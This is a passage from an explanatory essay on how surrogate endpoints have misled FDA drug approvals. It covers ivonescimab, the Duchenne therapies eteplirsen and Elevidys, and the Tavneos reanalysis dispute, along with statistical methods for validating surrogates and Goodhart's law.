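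Part of the shift reflects a change in the kinds of drugs approved. Chemotherapy made up 40 percent of approvals in the first period and 4 percent in the last. Many newer drugs target a mutation that few patients have, which makes a large randomized trial difficult. Some shrink tumours so often that the effect is obvious without such a trial.

Richard Pazdur, who then led the FDA's cancer centre, also defended regular approval based on surrogate endpoints when a company adds a new use for a drug. In Citeline's *Supplemental Oncology Approvals* he called this "reverse accelerated approval", since evidence from the first use can serve as confirmation for the second. This reasoning works well if the drug has already lengthened life in a late stage of a cancer and the new use is for an earlier stage. It is less convincing when the two uses are for different cancers, as with bevacizumab, which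 had lengthened lives in colorectal cancer before the FDA approved it for breast cancer.

### The refusal of ivonescimab

The FDA was stricter in November 2026, when it refused to approve ivonescimab, an antibody that blocks both VEGF and PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. The Chinese company Akeso developed it, and Summit Therapeutics holds the American rights. Summit wanted to sell it for use with chemotherapy against lung cancers that have a mutation in the EGFR gene and have grown despite a drug aimed at that mutation.

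Summit's application for ivonescimab relied on the HARMONi trial, which randomly assigned 438 patients to chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or placebo. Median progression-free survival was significantly longer on ivonescimab, at 6.8 months compared with 4.4 on placebo. Median overall survival was 16.8 months on ivonescimab and 14.0 on placebo. The hazard ratio for death was 0.79, but the p-value of 0.057 was above the trial's significance threshold of 0.0448. Summit applied even though the FDA had told the company in 2025 that it would need a significant survival benefit, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s Potential Keytruda Rival Gets November FDA Decision Date* (2026).

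Gardner (2026) reported in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that the FDA had concluded the delay in tumour growth was not enough by itself to outweigh the risks. In its full letter, which BioSpace summarized, the agency called the delay "modest" and pointed to serious immune reactions and the known side effects of blocking VEGF. It also questioned whether the result applied to Americans. Of the 275 progressions and deaths in the main analysis, 257 occurred in patients enrolled in China. The FDA had raised this problem with Summit in March 2023 and May 2025.

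The imbalance arose because Akeso and Summit had moved patients from an earlier Chinese trial into HARMONi to save time. At the main analysis, median follow-up was 32.7 months for Asian patients and 9.2 months for Western patients. Summit later reported that the hazard ratio for death among the 165 Western patients had fallen from 0.98 to 0.84 and then to 0.76 (Fierce Pharma's *Summit Therapeutics updates ivonescimab survival data ahead of FDA decision date*). The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.10, which is compatible with a large benefit or a slight harm. Summit's updated figure for the whole trial combined these newer Western data with Asian data from April 2025, and the FDA treated it as exploratory.

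Ivonescimab may well lengthen life. The estimated gain in survival of 2.8 months is close to the delay in progression, and a p-value of 0.057 is hardly evidence that the drug has no effect. But the FDA had good reason not to accept progression-free survival as sufficient, because it has been a poor guide to overall survival in advanced lung cancer. The agency had done the opposite with aducanumab, relying on a surrogate after the clinical results were inconclusive. For ivonescimab, the FDA has asked Summit to run a new trial in several regions. Summit is meanwhile testing ivonescimab plus chemotherapy against pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy as a first treatment for lung cancer.

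## Duchenne muscular dystrophy: treatments that make the protein being measured

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Since 2016 the FDA has approved several treatments for it because they made patients' muscles produce more dystrophin or an engineered substitute. The surrogate is therefore the product of the treatment itself, whereas cholesterol and cancer drugs change something that the body or a tumour already makes. Three randomized trials have since tested whether such treatments improve movement, and all three missed their main goal. Two boys who received the gene therapy Elevidys died of liver failure.

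### Dystrophin and the course of the disease

About one boy in 3,600 is born with Duchenne, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that has criticized the Elevidys approval. The faulty gene is on the X chromosome, so girls, who have a second copy, rarely develop the disease. Dystrophin connects a muscle cell's internal skeleton to its outer membrane. Without it, ordinary movement damages the membrane and the muscle gradually dies. Most boys with the disease can no longer walk by early adolescence and die in their thirties.

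Boys with Duchenne who take steroids often gain strength until they are about six and then start to lose it, some much faster than others. This makes a trial of a year or two hard to interpret.

Mutations in the same gene can also cause Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease in which patients make a shortened but partly working dystrophin. Some people with Becker are missing large pieces of the gene but have few symptoms. Both kinds of treatment described here are meant to make Duchenne more like Becker.

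Dystrophin looked like a promising surrogate because its absence causes the disease, much as HIV causes AIDS. But nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy needs for his muscles to work noticeably better.

### Eteplirsen and the dispute inside the FDA

Eteplirsen (Exondys 51), from the American company Sarepta Therapeutics, is an antisense oligonucleotide like pelacarsen. Cells read the dystrophin gene in segments called exons. Many patients are missing some exons, which causes the cell to misread the instructions after the gap. Eteplirsen makes the cell skip exon 51 as well, so that the remaining exons fit together and the cell can make a shortened dystrophin. It can help only the roughly 14 percent of patients with a suitable mutation.

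In the main trial, eight boys took eteplirsen and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, after which all 12 took the drug. According to the drug's label, their dystrophin averaged 0.93 percent of the healthy level after 180 weeks. In a second study, dystrophin rose from 0.16 percent to 0.44 percent of the healthy level in 48 weeks among the 12 boys with usable biopsies. Sarepta had earlier reported much larger gains by counting the muscle fibres that contained any amount of dystrophin.

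Untreated patients typically have less than 3 percent of normal dystrophin, according to Medical Brief's *FDA accelerated approval for Duchenne drug questioned*. So the average boy on eteplirsen still had a dystrophin level within the range typical of untreated patients.

In April 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval of eteplirsen, and the agency's own reviewers also opposed it. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, reasoning that even a small rise in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed to the commissioner and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen that September.

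Unger had the stronger scientific argument. A treatment can clearly raise dystrophin but by too little to help patients, and the FDA had no data showing that 1 percent was enough. Ten years later, eteplirsen's label still says that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial.

### ESSENCE and the other exon-skipping drugs

The FDA approved three more exon-skipping drugs on the same surrogate. Golodirsen (Vyondys 53), approved in 2019, and casimersen (Amondys 45), approved in 2021, are also from Sarepta. According to their labels, average dystrophin reached about 1.0 percent of normal with golodirsen and 1.7 percent with casimersen. It reached about 6 percent with viltolarsen, from another company, but in a randomized trial that drug did not significantly shorten the time boys took to stand up.

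ESSENCE, the confirmatory trial for golodirsen and casimersen, randomly assigned 225 boys aged 6 to 13 to one of the drugs or placebo and measured how fast they could climb four steps after 96 weeks. Sarepta (2026) reported a difference of 0.06 steps per second in favor of the treated boys (p = 0.309). That implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.18, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

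Sarepta blames the pandemic. When it left out 23 boys who took their first stair test during the worst of the disruption, the difference doubled to 0.12 steps per second, with a p-value of 0.050. Many of the boys affected by COVID-19 had missed consecutive doses, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial for Exon 45 & 53 Skipping* (2025).

This explanation is incomplete. For a tenth of the patients to halve the overall result, treated boys in that tenth must have done worse than boys on placebo by very roughly half a step per second. Missed doses could eliminate a benefit but could hardly produce a deficit that large. Chance or unreliable first measurements must explain much of the deficit, and Sarepta chose to exclude these patients after seeing the data.

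Sarepta has nevertheless asked the FDA to convert both drugs to traditional approval, and expects a decision by 28 February 2027. Its application also relies on patients treated in ordinary practice, including patients on golodirsen, which Sarepta says delayed the need for a ventilator at night by 7.5 years. These comparisons are not randomized, so they have the same weakness as the long-term data on lecanemab. The exon-skipping drugs earned the company about $240 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Sarepta (2026)).

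### Elevidys and its approval in 2023

Elevidys uses a harmless virus to carry a gene into muscle cells in a single infusion. The full dystrophin gene is too long to fit inside the virus, so Sarepta built a shorter one. Its protein, micro-dystrophin, contains selected parts of natural dystrophin and is about a third of the size, at 138 kilodaltons compared with 427 (AABB's *FDA Approves First Gene Therapy for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy in Children* (2023)).

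FDA staff doubted from early on that micro-dystrophin would predict benefit, and raised the concern in at least four meetings with Sarepta, according to Citeline's *Elevidys Clinical Development*. In the first placebo-controlled trial, Study 102, which included 41 boys aged 4 to 7, the treated group did no better than the placebo group on the North Star Ambulatory Assessment. The assessment scores 17 activities, such as standing, hopping and climbing a step, for a maximum of 34 points.

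The younger boys seemed to do better, with four- and five-year-olds gaining 4.3 points on Elevidys and 1.9 on placebo. Those with more micro-dystrophin also tended to score higher. But only eight treated boys were in this age group, and nobody had planned to test it separately. The clinical, statistical and pharmacology reviewers all recommended rejection. Outside advisers voted 8 to 6 in favour of approval, after families showed videos of boys moving better following treatment.

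Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, sided with the advisers and granted accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds in June 2023. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks agreed that the data for older boys did not support the surrogate. He argued that it was reasonable to accept less certainty because the disease is irreversible and the younger boys could lose the chance to benefit while they waited. A larger trial had already enrolled all its patients and would soon test whether the treatment worked.

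### The EMBARK trial

That trial, EMBARK, randomly assigned 125 boys aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys (63) or placebo (62), without telling families or doctors which. Marks set out the results after a year in a second memo in June 2024:

| | Difference from placebo (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| North Star score (main outcome) | +0.65 points | 0.24 |
| Time to rise from the floor | −0.64 seconds (−1.06 to −0.23) | 0.0025 |
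| Time to walk or run 10 metres | −0.42 seconds (−0.71 to −0.13) | 0.0048 |
| Time to climb four steps | −0.36 seconds (−0.71 to −0.01) | 0.041 |
| Time to walk or run 100 metres | −3.29 seconds (−8.28 to +1.70) | 0.19 |

Elevidys missed the trial's main goal. The advantage in four- and five-year-olds, which the 2023 approval had depended on, shrank from 2.4 points to 1.3 and was not statistically significant.

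The timed tests are harder to dismiss. The result for rising from the floor would remain statistically significant after a correction for ten comparisons, which matters because a trial that measures many things will usually find something by chance. The FDA had also accepted that test and the stair climb as main outcomes for two other Duchenne drugs. Elevidys often causes vomiting, so some families may have guessed their son's treatment, and a boy who is urged on may run faster. Even so, Elevidys probably has a small real effect on how quickly boys get up and walk.

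Marks compared the gains with published estimates of the smallest yearly change in speed that matters to patients, and found two of them "well above" the threshold. His figures don't support this. The memo gives the gain in rising speed as 0.4 per second, which is outside its own confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. The correct figure must be about 0.04, compared with a threshold of 0.023. For stair climbing, the memo compares a gain of 0.16 *steps* per second with a threshold of 0.035 *tasks* per second. If a task means climbing all four steps, the gain was 0.04 tasks per second, barely above the threshold. Marks acknowledged that the gain in walking speed fell short of its threshold. By the same standard, the difference in ESSENCE was less than half of what would matter to patients.

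### The wider approval and the deaths of 2025

The FDA's staff reviewers concluded that EMBARK's results "argue against traditional approval", as MedCity News reported. Marks overruled them again. On 20 June 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys traditional approval for everyone aged four or over who could still walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

Sarepta had micro-dystrophin measurements from only eight patients who could not walk. Six of them lost an average of 3.8 points on a test of arm function, compared with 6.3 points in an outside group of untreated patients. Marks relied mainly on the link between micro-dystrophin and movement in boys who could walk. He assumed that the link would also hold in patients who could not, because the gene works in the same way in both groups.

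In March and June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys. A third patient died after receiving a different, experimental Sarepta gene therapy for another muscle disease. The dose of Elevidys rises with body weight, so older boys receive more virus in total, which may have increased the risk. Eight patients were far too few to reveal such a risk, and a muscle biopsy does not show liver damage.

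In November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most serious kind, to Elevidys and withdrew the drug's approval for patients who cannot walk. The label is still limited to patients aged four or over who can walk in late 2026. Sarepta is testing sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in about 25 patients who cannot walk to see whether it protects the liver. The company expects the first full results early in 2027.

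The company's newer evidence on benefit looks better than the results from EMBARK's first year. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports that, over three years, the speed at which boys in the trial could rise from the floor declined 73 percent more slowly than it did in untreated boys outside the trial. In autumn 2026, Sarepta (2026) reported a benefit over two years in boys treated between the ages of 8 and 12, again using an outside comparison group. These results are encouraging, because a treatment that preserves muscle should show a growing advantage as untreated boys decline. But the placebo group in EMBARK received Elevidys after the first year, which ended the randomized comparison. In 2023, Marks himself found outside comparisons unhelpful because the disease varies so much and care keeps improving.

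### Whether micro-dystrophin does the work of dystrophin

To measure micro-dystrophin, doctors take a small piece of muscle 12 weeks after the infusion, and a laboratory compares the amount of the new protein with the amount of dystrophin in healthy muscle. A high reading proves that the virus reached the muscle and that the cells are using the gene, but not that the protein protects the membrane. A boy at 100 percent has as much micro-dystrophin as a healthy boy has dystrophin, but each micro-dystrophin molecule is missing two-thirds of the normal protein. David Rind, writing in a *JAMA* journal, argued that the FDA may have "stretched the meaning of a surrogate outcome".

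Sarepta has three replies. The first is that people with Becker show that a shortened dystrophin can work, although that supports the general idea more than this particular protein. The second is that the therapy worked in animals. The third is the best, because it comes from patients in EMBARK. Damaged muscle leaks the enzyme creatine kinase into the blood, and after a year its level had fallen by about 5,100 units per litre on Elevidys and 800 on placebo. Both groups were taking the same dose of steroids by then, so micro-dystrophin probably does protect muscle to some extent.

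More micro-dystrophin does not necessarily mean more benefit. Only 17 treated boys in EMBARK had data on this link, with levels from zero to 167 percent of normal. The level accounted for about a third of the variation in walking and stair-climbing results, but with so few boys, the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to two-thirds. The correlation may also arise because boys with healthier muscle take up the gene better. There was no clear link with the time to rise from the floor, the test on which Elevidys had its most convincing effect.

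Regulators also can learn little about one engineered protein from results with another. Public Citizen points out that micro-dystrophin did not predict benefit in a trial of another Duchenne gene therapy. Sarepta's competitor REGENXBIO makes a version that includes a section of dystrophin missing from Sarepta's. REGENXBIO's chief medical officer told Fierce Biotech that boys' movement correlates with the level of his company's protein but not of Sarepta's, because not all micro-dystrophins are equal (*Regenxbio reaps pivotal win for Duchenne muscular dystrophy gene therapy*). He has a product to sell, and his evidence comes from nine boys. But if he is right, the FDA cannot treat all micro-dystrophins as a single surrogate, and REGENXBIO would have to validate its own.

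REGENXBIO's main trial instead counted how many boys reached 10 percent of the normal level, and 28 of 30 did. The FDA recommended a randomized trial, but in June 2026 the company said it would apply for accelerated approval anyway (BioSpace's *REGENXBIO bets on FDA flexibility with filing plans for Duchenne gene therapy*). When regulators judge a treatment by how much of a protein it produces, the company that designs the protein can make it easier to produce without making it work better. A computer search could take this much further.

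### The case for not waiting

Families and many clinicians answer that Duchenne kills everyone who has it and that better trials may never come. The ESSENCE trial took nearly nine years, most of them spent finding enough boys with the right mutations, and families had to accept that their sons might spend up to two years on placebo while growing weaker. "Our families cannot wait," said Pat Furlong, founder of Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, in a statement released by REGENXBIO (2026). Crystal Proud, a neurologist who treats children with Duchenne, said on a Sarepta call that the benefits of Elevidys had been "tangible and measurable" and matched what she saw in her own patients.

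They are right about the trials. EMBARK studied boys around the age when function peaks, and a year may be too short for a difference between treated and untreated boys to appear. The confidence interval for its main result runs from about −0.4 to 1.7 points, so a useful benefit is still possible. Marks also had a point in writing that partial correction could decide whether a boy can still climb stairs.

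A noisy scale makes a failed trial less conclusive, but it is no reason to think that the protein level is a better guide. The same variation between boys also makes home videos and a doctor's impressions less reliable.

Waiting also has a benefit specific to gene therapy. Patients can stop taking eteplirsen if a better treatment becomes available, but those who receive Elevidys develop antibodies against the virus that may prevent any later gene therapy of the same type from working. Marks raised this in 2023 as a reason not to treat older boys with something that might be ineffective. If REGENXBIO's version or another one proves clearly better, boys who have already had Elevidys may be unable to use it.

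## Why these surrogates failed and what statistical validation can show

Some of these surrogates failed because they did not cause the disease, others because they were only part of the cause, and others because the drug did harm that the surrogate did not measure. Statisticians can estimate from past trials how well a surrogate has predicted benefit, but these estimates are much less reliable for a drug that works in a new way.

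### The cases side by side

The table includes two surrogates that worked, viral load and LDL cholesterol. The last column gives the most likely reason for each result, though several of these reasons are still disputed.

| Surrogate and treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on patients | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral load, combination HIV therapy | Virus suppressed | Far fewer AIDS illnesses and deaths | The virus causes the disease |
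| LDL cholesterol, statins | Down 39 mg/dL | 22% fewer major vascular events | LDL particles build up plaque |
| CD4 count, early zidovudine | About 30 cells higher | No survival benefit | Rise too small or brief, or cells that worked poorly |
| Extra heartbeats, encainide and flecainide | At least 80% fewer | 2.5 times the risk of death | Drugs made ischaemia more dangerous |
| HbA1c, rosiglitazone | Lower | Twice the risk of heart failure | Fluid retention |
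| HbA1c, intensive treatment in ACCORD | 1.1 points lower | Death rate 22% higher | Unknown, possibly the drugs |
| HDL cholesterol, torcetrapib | Up 72% | Death rate 58% higher | HDL not protective, and harmful side effects |
| Lp(a), pelacarsen | Down 78% | No fewer heart attacks or strokes | Unclear, possibly treatment too late |
| Amyloid plaque, aducanumab | Down 59 to 71% | Slower decline in one of two trials | Other processes drive late decline |
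| Tumour growth, bevacizumab in breast cancer | Delayed 1 to 6 months | No significant survival benefit | Delay too short to matter or to detect |
| Tumour growth, venetoclax in myeloma | Hazard ratio 0.58 | No survival benefit, early excess of deaths | Fatal infections |
| Dystrophin, golodirsen and casimersen | 1.0 to 1.7% of normal | No significant gain in stair climbing | Too little protein |
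| Micro-dystrophin, Elevidys | New protein in muscle | Main goal missed, small gains in speed | Protein only partly replaces dystrophin |

A large effect on the surrogate did not guarantee success. Statins succeeded while lowering LDL cholesterol by about 30 percent, a much smaller change than torcetrapib made to HDL or pelacarsen to Lp(a). Every surrogate in the table had a plausible mechanism, so that was not enough either. Viral load and LDL cholesterol also had support from many randomized trials that counted illnesses or deaths. Lp(a) had strong genetic evidence, but no earlier trial had tested a drug that lowered Lp(a) and little else.

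### Three causal routes to failure

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described how a surrogate can mislead even when it correlates closely with the outcome. Fleming later used the slogan "a correlate does not a surrogate make" in a talk to the Institute of Medicine.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. The disease, or something linked to it, affects both, so they are correlated in untreated patients, but changing the surrogate does not change the outcome. Fleming's example was mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Pregnant women with higher CD4 counts are much less likely to infect their babies, yet raising the count with the drug interleukin-2 late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission. HDL cholesterol is the clearest example in the table.

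The surrogate may also lie on only one of several paths to the clinical outcome. A drug that blocks this path leaves the others open, so patients benefit less than the change in the surrogate would predict. This seems to be true of amyloid in people who already have symptoms of Alzheimer's disease.

Relying on a surrogate can also lead researchers to reject an effective drug, if the drug works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Researchers once planned to judge gamma-interferon, a treatment for children with a rare immune disorder, by whether it helped the children's cells kill bacteria. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a placebo-controlled trial that counted serious infections instead. The drug cut infections by 70 percent but had no effect on measured bacterial killing, so a trial based on the surrogate would have rejected an effective treatment.

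Finally, a drug can have other effects that bypass the surrogate. Rosiglitazone, venetoclax and the antiarrhythmic drugs are examples. Fleming added epoetin, which raises the haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. In a trial of patients with kidney failure, each 10-point rise in haematocrit went with a 30 percent lower risk of death. A high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter. Instead, they rose by about 30 percent, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

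A surrogate can fail for several reasons at once, as probably happened with torcetrapib. A trial measures only the sum of a drug's effects, so researchers usually need evidence from other drugs or laboratory work to separate them.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

Fleming and DeMets described what happens inside the patient. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided Goodhart's law into four types, which also cover how people choose and measure candidates. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the law as a problem of delegation, in which one party has a goal and relies on another to pursue it. The FDA is in a similar position when it relies on companies to find drugs that help patients.

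Regressional failure occurs because a proxy score reflects the goal plus some error. Choosing the highest scorers partly selects for lucky errors, so they tend to do worse on the goal than their scores suggest, even if the proxy is right on average. Bevacizumab is a reasonable example, because later breast cancer trials found that it delayed tumour growth by much less than in the trial that won it approval. However, that error was in measuring the surrogate rather than in the link between the surrogate and survival.

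In an **extremal** failure, the proxy tracks the goal over its usual range but stops tracking it when someone pushes the proxy beyond that range. Micro-dystrophin may be a better example than ACCORD or the epoetin trial, since it is much shorter than the natural proteins that inspired it. The two trials seem to fit because they aimed for normal values in very ill patients, and Fleming cited both as evidence that with some surrogates "more isn't always better". In both trials, though, the patients who came closest to normal did best, so the extreme value may have been harmless and the treatment that doctors used to pursue it may have done the damage.

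In the **causal** type, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. This matches Fleming's surrogate off the causal path, and HDL cholesterol is again the best example. Extra heartbeats fit only partly. If they were merely a sign of damaged heart muscle, that would explain why suppressing them saved nobody, but not why the drugs killed people. None of the four types clearly covers side effects, which is a serious gap when applying them to drugs. Pelacarsen is also hard to classify, because the genetic evidence suggests that Lp(a) does cause heart disease.

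A failure is **adversarial** when someone who gains from a high score raises it without advancing the goal. A mild version is choosing the most flattering of several defensible measures, as Sarepta arguably did when it counted muscle fibres with any dystrophin. The FDA has alleged a much more serious case involving the drug Tavneos.

### The dispute over Tavneos

Tavneos (avacopan) treats a group of rare, dangerous diseases in which the immune system attacks the blood vessels. ChemoCentryx developed it, and Amgen bought the company in 2022. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 based on a single trial, ADVOCATE, which randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or to a tapering course of the steroid prednisone. All of them also took standard drugs that suppress the immune system.

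The outcome in dispute was sustained remission after a year. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient had received decided whether the patient was in remission, based on a clinician's score of disease activity and on recent steroid use. Remission is a clinical endpoint, so Tavneos is not a case of surrogate failure, but it is relevant because people can manipulate any measure that depends on judgment. A clinician's score may be easier to manipulate than a blood test.

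According to the FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), the company locked the trial's database and learned who had taken which treatment on 5 November 2019. The first analysis gave a p-value of 0.1025, so avacopan had not beaten prednisone. Company staff who had seen these results then picked nine patients for the committee's chair to reassess. He reclassified five avacopan patients as being in sustained remission, which raised that group's remission rate by about three percentage points. After the company locked the database again on 20 November, the p-value was 0.0132.

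The application to the FDA contained only the second result. Even with that result, the agency's main review team recommended against approval, and its outside advisers were split. The FDA learned of the first analysis in 2025 from an expert report in a shareholder lawsuit. It now wants to withdraw the drug for lack of evidence that it works and for untrue statements in the application.

Amgen (2026) denies that anyone manipulated the results. It says that staff were correcting a few cases in which the committee had misapplied the trial's rules, that nobody altered any clinical data, and that the person who reassessed the nine patients did not know which treatment they had received. Amgen also denies that the application contained untrue statements, but it concedes that it would have handled the matter differently and calls it unfortunate that the FDA was not told.

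The FDA has the better argument about the statistics. The nine corrections may all have been right, but the staff chose which patients to review after seeing a disappointing result. The agency says the staff looked mainly at patients whom the committee had counted as not in remission despite a perfect activity score. That search would miss errors in the drug's favour. Three of the nine patients were on prednisone, but the committee's chair reconsidered only their status at 26 weeks, which could not affect the one-year result.

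Amgen also paid for a new review of every patient by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, whose reviewers did not know which treatment each patient had received. It reports that avacopan was no worse than prednisone at 26 weeks and at one year. That result could matter to patients who want to avoid steroids, but in 2016 the FDA had told ChemoCentryx that the drug would have to do better than prednisone at one year.

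The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's main paper in June 2026 at the request of two of its authors, who said they had not known about the second round of judging (BioSpace, *Amgen’s Tavneos troubles continue as NEJM retracts pivotal publication*). The European Union revoked the drug's authorization in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Canada is also removing the drug but will supply existing patients until 22 May 2027 (Health Canada, *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*). Britain says it intends to follow (UA.News, *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*). Amgen has asked the FDA for a hearing.

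### Prentice's criterion

Statisticians have tried since the 1980s to define what would make a surrogate trustworthy. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the clinical outcome. To check this, researchers ask whether the surrogate predicts the outcome and whether it captures the whole effect of treatment. The second requirement means that, once they know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment should add nothing:

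P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Haematocrit met the first requirement but not the second. Patients with higher values lived longer, but among patients with the same value, those on the high dose of epoetin must have done worse on average.

It is very hard to prove that a surrogate captures a drug's full effect. Researchers can only fail to find a remaining effect after adjusting for the surrogate, and a small trial can easily miss one. Researchers often estimate the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains instead. If a drug changes the logarithm of the hazard ratio by −0.20, and by only −0.05 after adjustment for the surrogate, the surrogate explains 75 percent of the effect. These estimates are often so imprecise that they are compatible with almost any proportion. Because the surrogate is measured after randomization, hidden differences between patients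 can also distort the estimate.

Even when a surrogate correctly predicts one drug's clinical effect, it may not do so for the next. Fleming illustrated this with an imaginary diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent, exactly as its effect on HbA1c predicts. The drug might also have a benefit and a harm that HbA1c doesn't reflect and that happen to cancel out, while the next drug might have only the harm.

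### Trial-level R-squared and the surrogate threshold effect

A single trial says little about whether bigger effects on a surrogate bring bigger benefits. Since about 2000, statisticians have therefore preferred to compare many trials. Each trial supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, and researchers fit a line through them:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

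The percentages that researchers report for cancer surrogates such as progression-free survival are usually trial-level R-squared values. These measure how much of the variation across trials in treatment effects on the outcome is accounted for by treatment effects on the surrogate.

The FDA has run 15 such validation studies of cancer surrogates, and only one found a strong correlation with overall survival, according to *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo. Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". For example, relapse after colon cancer surgery predicts death well partly because it happens fairly close to death, so using relapse as the endpoint saves only a modest amount of time.

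R-squared is also easy to misread. With only ten or fifteen trials, the estimate can be far from the true value. If the drugs tested all had similar effects on the surrogate, R-squared will be low even for a good surrogate, because there is little variation to explain. A regulator also can't tell from an R-squared of 60 percent whether a particular drug is likely to help.

The surrogate threshold effect is a more direct answer to that question. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict, with 95 percent confidence, at least some benefit on the outcome. Suppose that in past trials the logarithm of the hazard ratio for death was on average half that for progression, and that 95 percent of new trials should fall within 0.2 of the value this relationship predicts. A drug then needs a hazard ratio for progression of 0.67 or lower, which corresponds to a log hazard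 ratio of −0.4 or lower. A drug with a hazard ratio for progression of 0.80 does not meet the threshold, because its predicted hazard ratio for death could be from 0.73 to 1.09.

(This simple version treats the drug's effect on progression as known exactly. In a real trial it is uncertain too, so the drug would have to do better than 0.67.)

The threshold is in the same units as the trial result, so a company can plan for it and a regulator can check whether a drug meets it. The finding that HIV drugs needed a CD4 advantage of at least 30 or 40 cells was a rough threshold of this kind. If no available drug can reach the threshold, the surrogate is of little use in approving drugs, whatever its R-squared. Passing the threshold doesn't prove that a drug lengthens lives. Venetoclax's hazard ratio of 0.58 for progression would have comfortably cleared the invented threshold of 0.67, yet there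 was no sign that the drug lengthened lives.

### How a better surrogate can mean worse outcomes

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still does harm. Side effects can cause this, as they probably did in CAST. Confounding can too, if healthier patients have better surrogate values for reasons unrelated to treatment. The paradox can arise even when a drug has no side effects and the surrogate causes the outcome in every patient.

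Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 1 unit in 90 percent of patients, and each unit improves their outcome by 0.1. In the other 10 percent it lowers the surrogate by 1 unit, and for them a unit is worth 2. The averages are:

- Surrogate: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8
- Outcome: 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.11

A trial that measured only the surrogate would look like a clear success, even though the average patient is worse off. The drug does net harm whenever a unit is worth more than 0.9 to the minority, which is nine times what it is worth to everyone else. Such a gap is plausible if a few patients are already close to a dangerous level.

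Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule the paradox out. It cannot occur if all three of these hold:

- Among treated patients, a higher surrogate value goes with a better outcome.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values upwards, and not just the average.
- At any given surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

If all patients in the example start at the same level, the drug violates the condition about the whole distribution, because a tenth of the treated patients end up below everyone in the control group. A regulator could check for this by counting how many patients got worse on the surrogate, as well as measuring how much the average improved. This check is imperfect, since some patients would have got worse anyway. A violated condition also does not prove that a drug is harmful, because the paradox may not occur even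 when one or more of the conditions are false.

### Why old validation may not apply to a new mechanism

All of these methods rely on data from drugs that researchers have already tested. Fleming uses "bridging" to mean applying a surrogate that worked for one kind of drug to a drug that works differently. If an older drug lowered LDL cholesterol and also improved other blood fats, researchers using LDL as the surrogate would attribute the whole benefit to lower LDL. They would then overestimate the benefit of a new drug that lowered only LDL. A new drug might also have a harmful effect that none of the older ones had.

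Fleming would ideally have each surrogate validated separately for each class of drug. This standard is demanding because companies would have to run large outcome trials of every new class before anyone could use the surrogate for it. An audience member suggested testing many different mechanisms instead. Fleming agreed that consistent results would support a surrogate, but pointed out that lipids had seemed to have this support until torcetrapib. His warning is fair, although LDL has since predicted benefit for several more kinds of drug. Consistent results across mechanisms reduce the risk that a surrogate will fail for the next mechanism, but do not eliminate it.

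Hsiao and Parast (2026) try to quantify that risk in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. They argue that the risk matters for a new trial that measures only the surrogate, because researchers measured the outcome in past trials and already know whether the paradox occurred in them.

Their method starts with a set of completed trials that measured both. For the treated and control groups separately, it estimates an average curve linking the surrogate to the outcome, and how far the curves of individual trials stray from that average. It then generates several hundred plausible curves for the new trial, applies them to the surrogate values that patients in that trial actually had, and calculates the treatment's effect on the outcome each time. The share of these simulated effects that are harmful is the "resilience probability". If 15 of 500 are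 harmful, it is 3 percent. (Despite the name, a low value is the reassuring one.)

This is more realistic than assuming that the old relationship carries over unchanged, and unlike some earlier methods, it does not require the curves to be straight lines. But it assumes that the new trial differs from the old ones only about as much as they differ from one another. If all the completed trials tested statins, their curves would probably be similar, and the method would give a low probability of harm for a drug like torcetrapib. Its predictions would be most certain when the past drugs were most alike, even though similar drugs provide little evidence about a new mechanism.

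The method also estimates only the chance of harm. A drug like pelacarsen, with no apparent effect in either direction, could be useless to patients without being an example of the paradox. The method needs a reasonable number of completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and hardly any exist for an engineered protein such as micro-dystrophin.

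## What happens when a search algorithm optimizes a proxy

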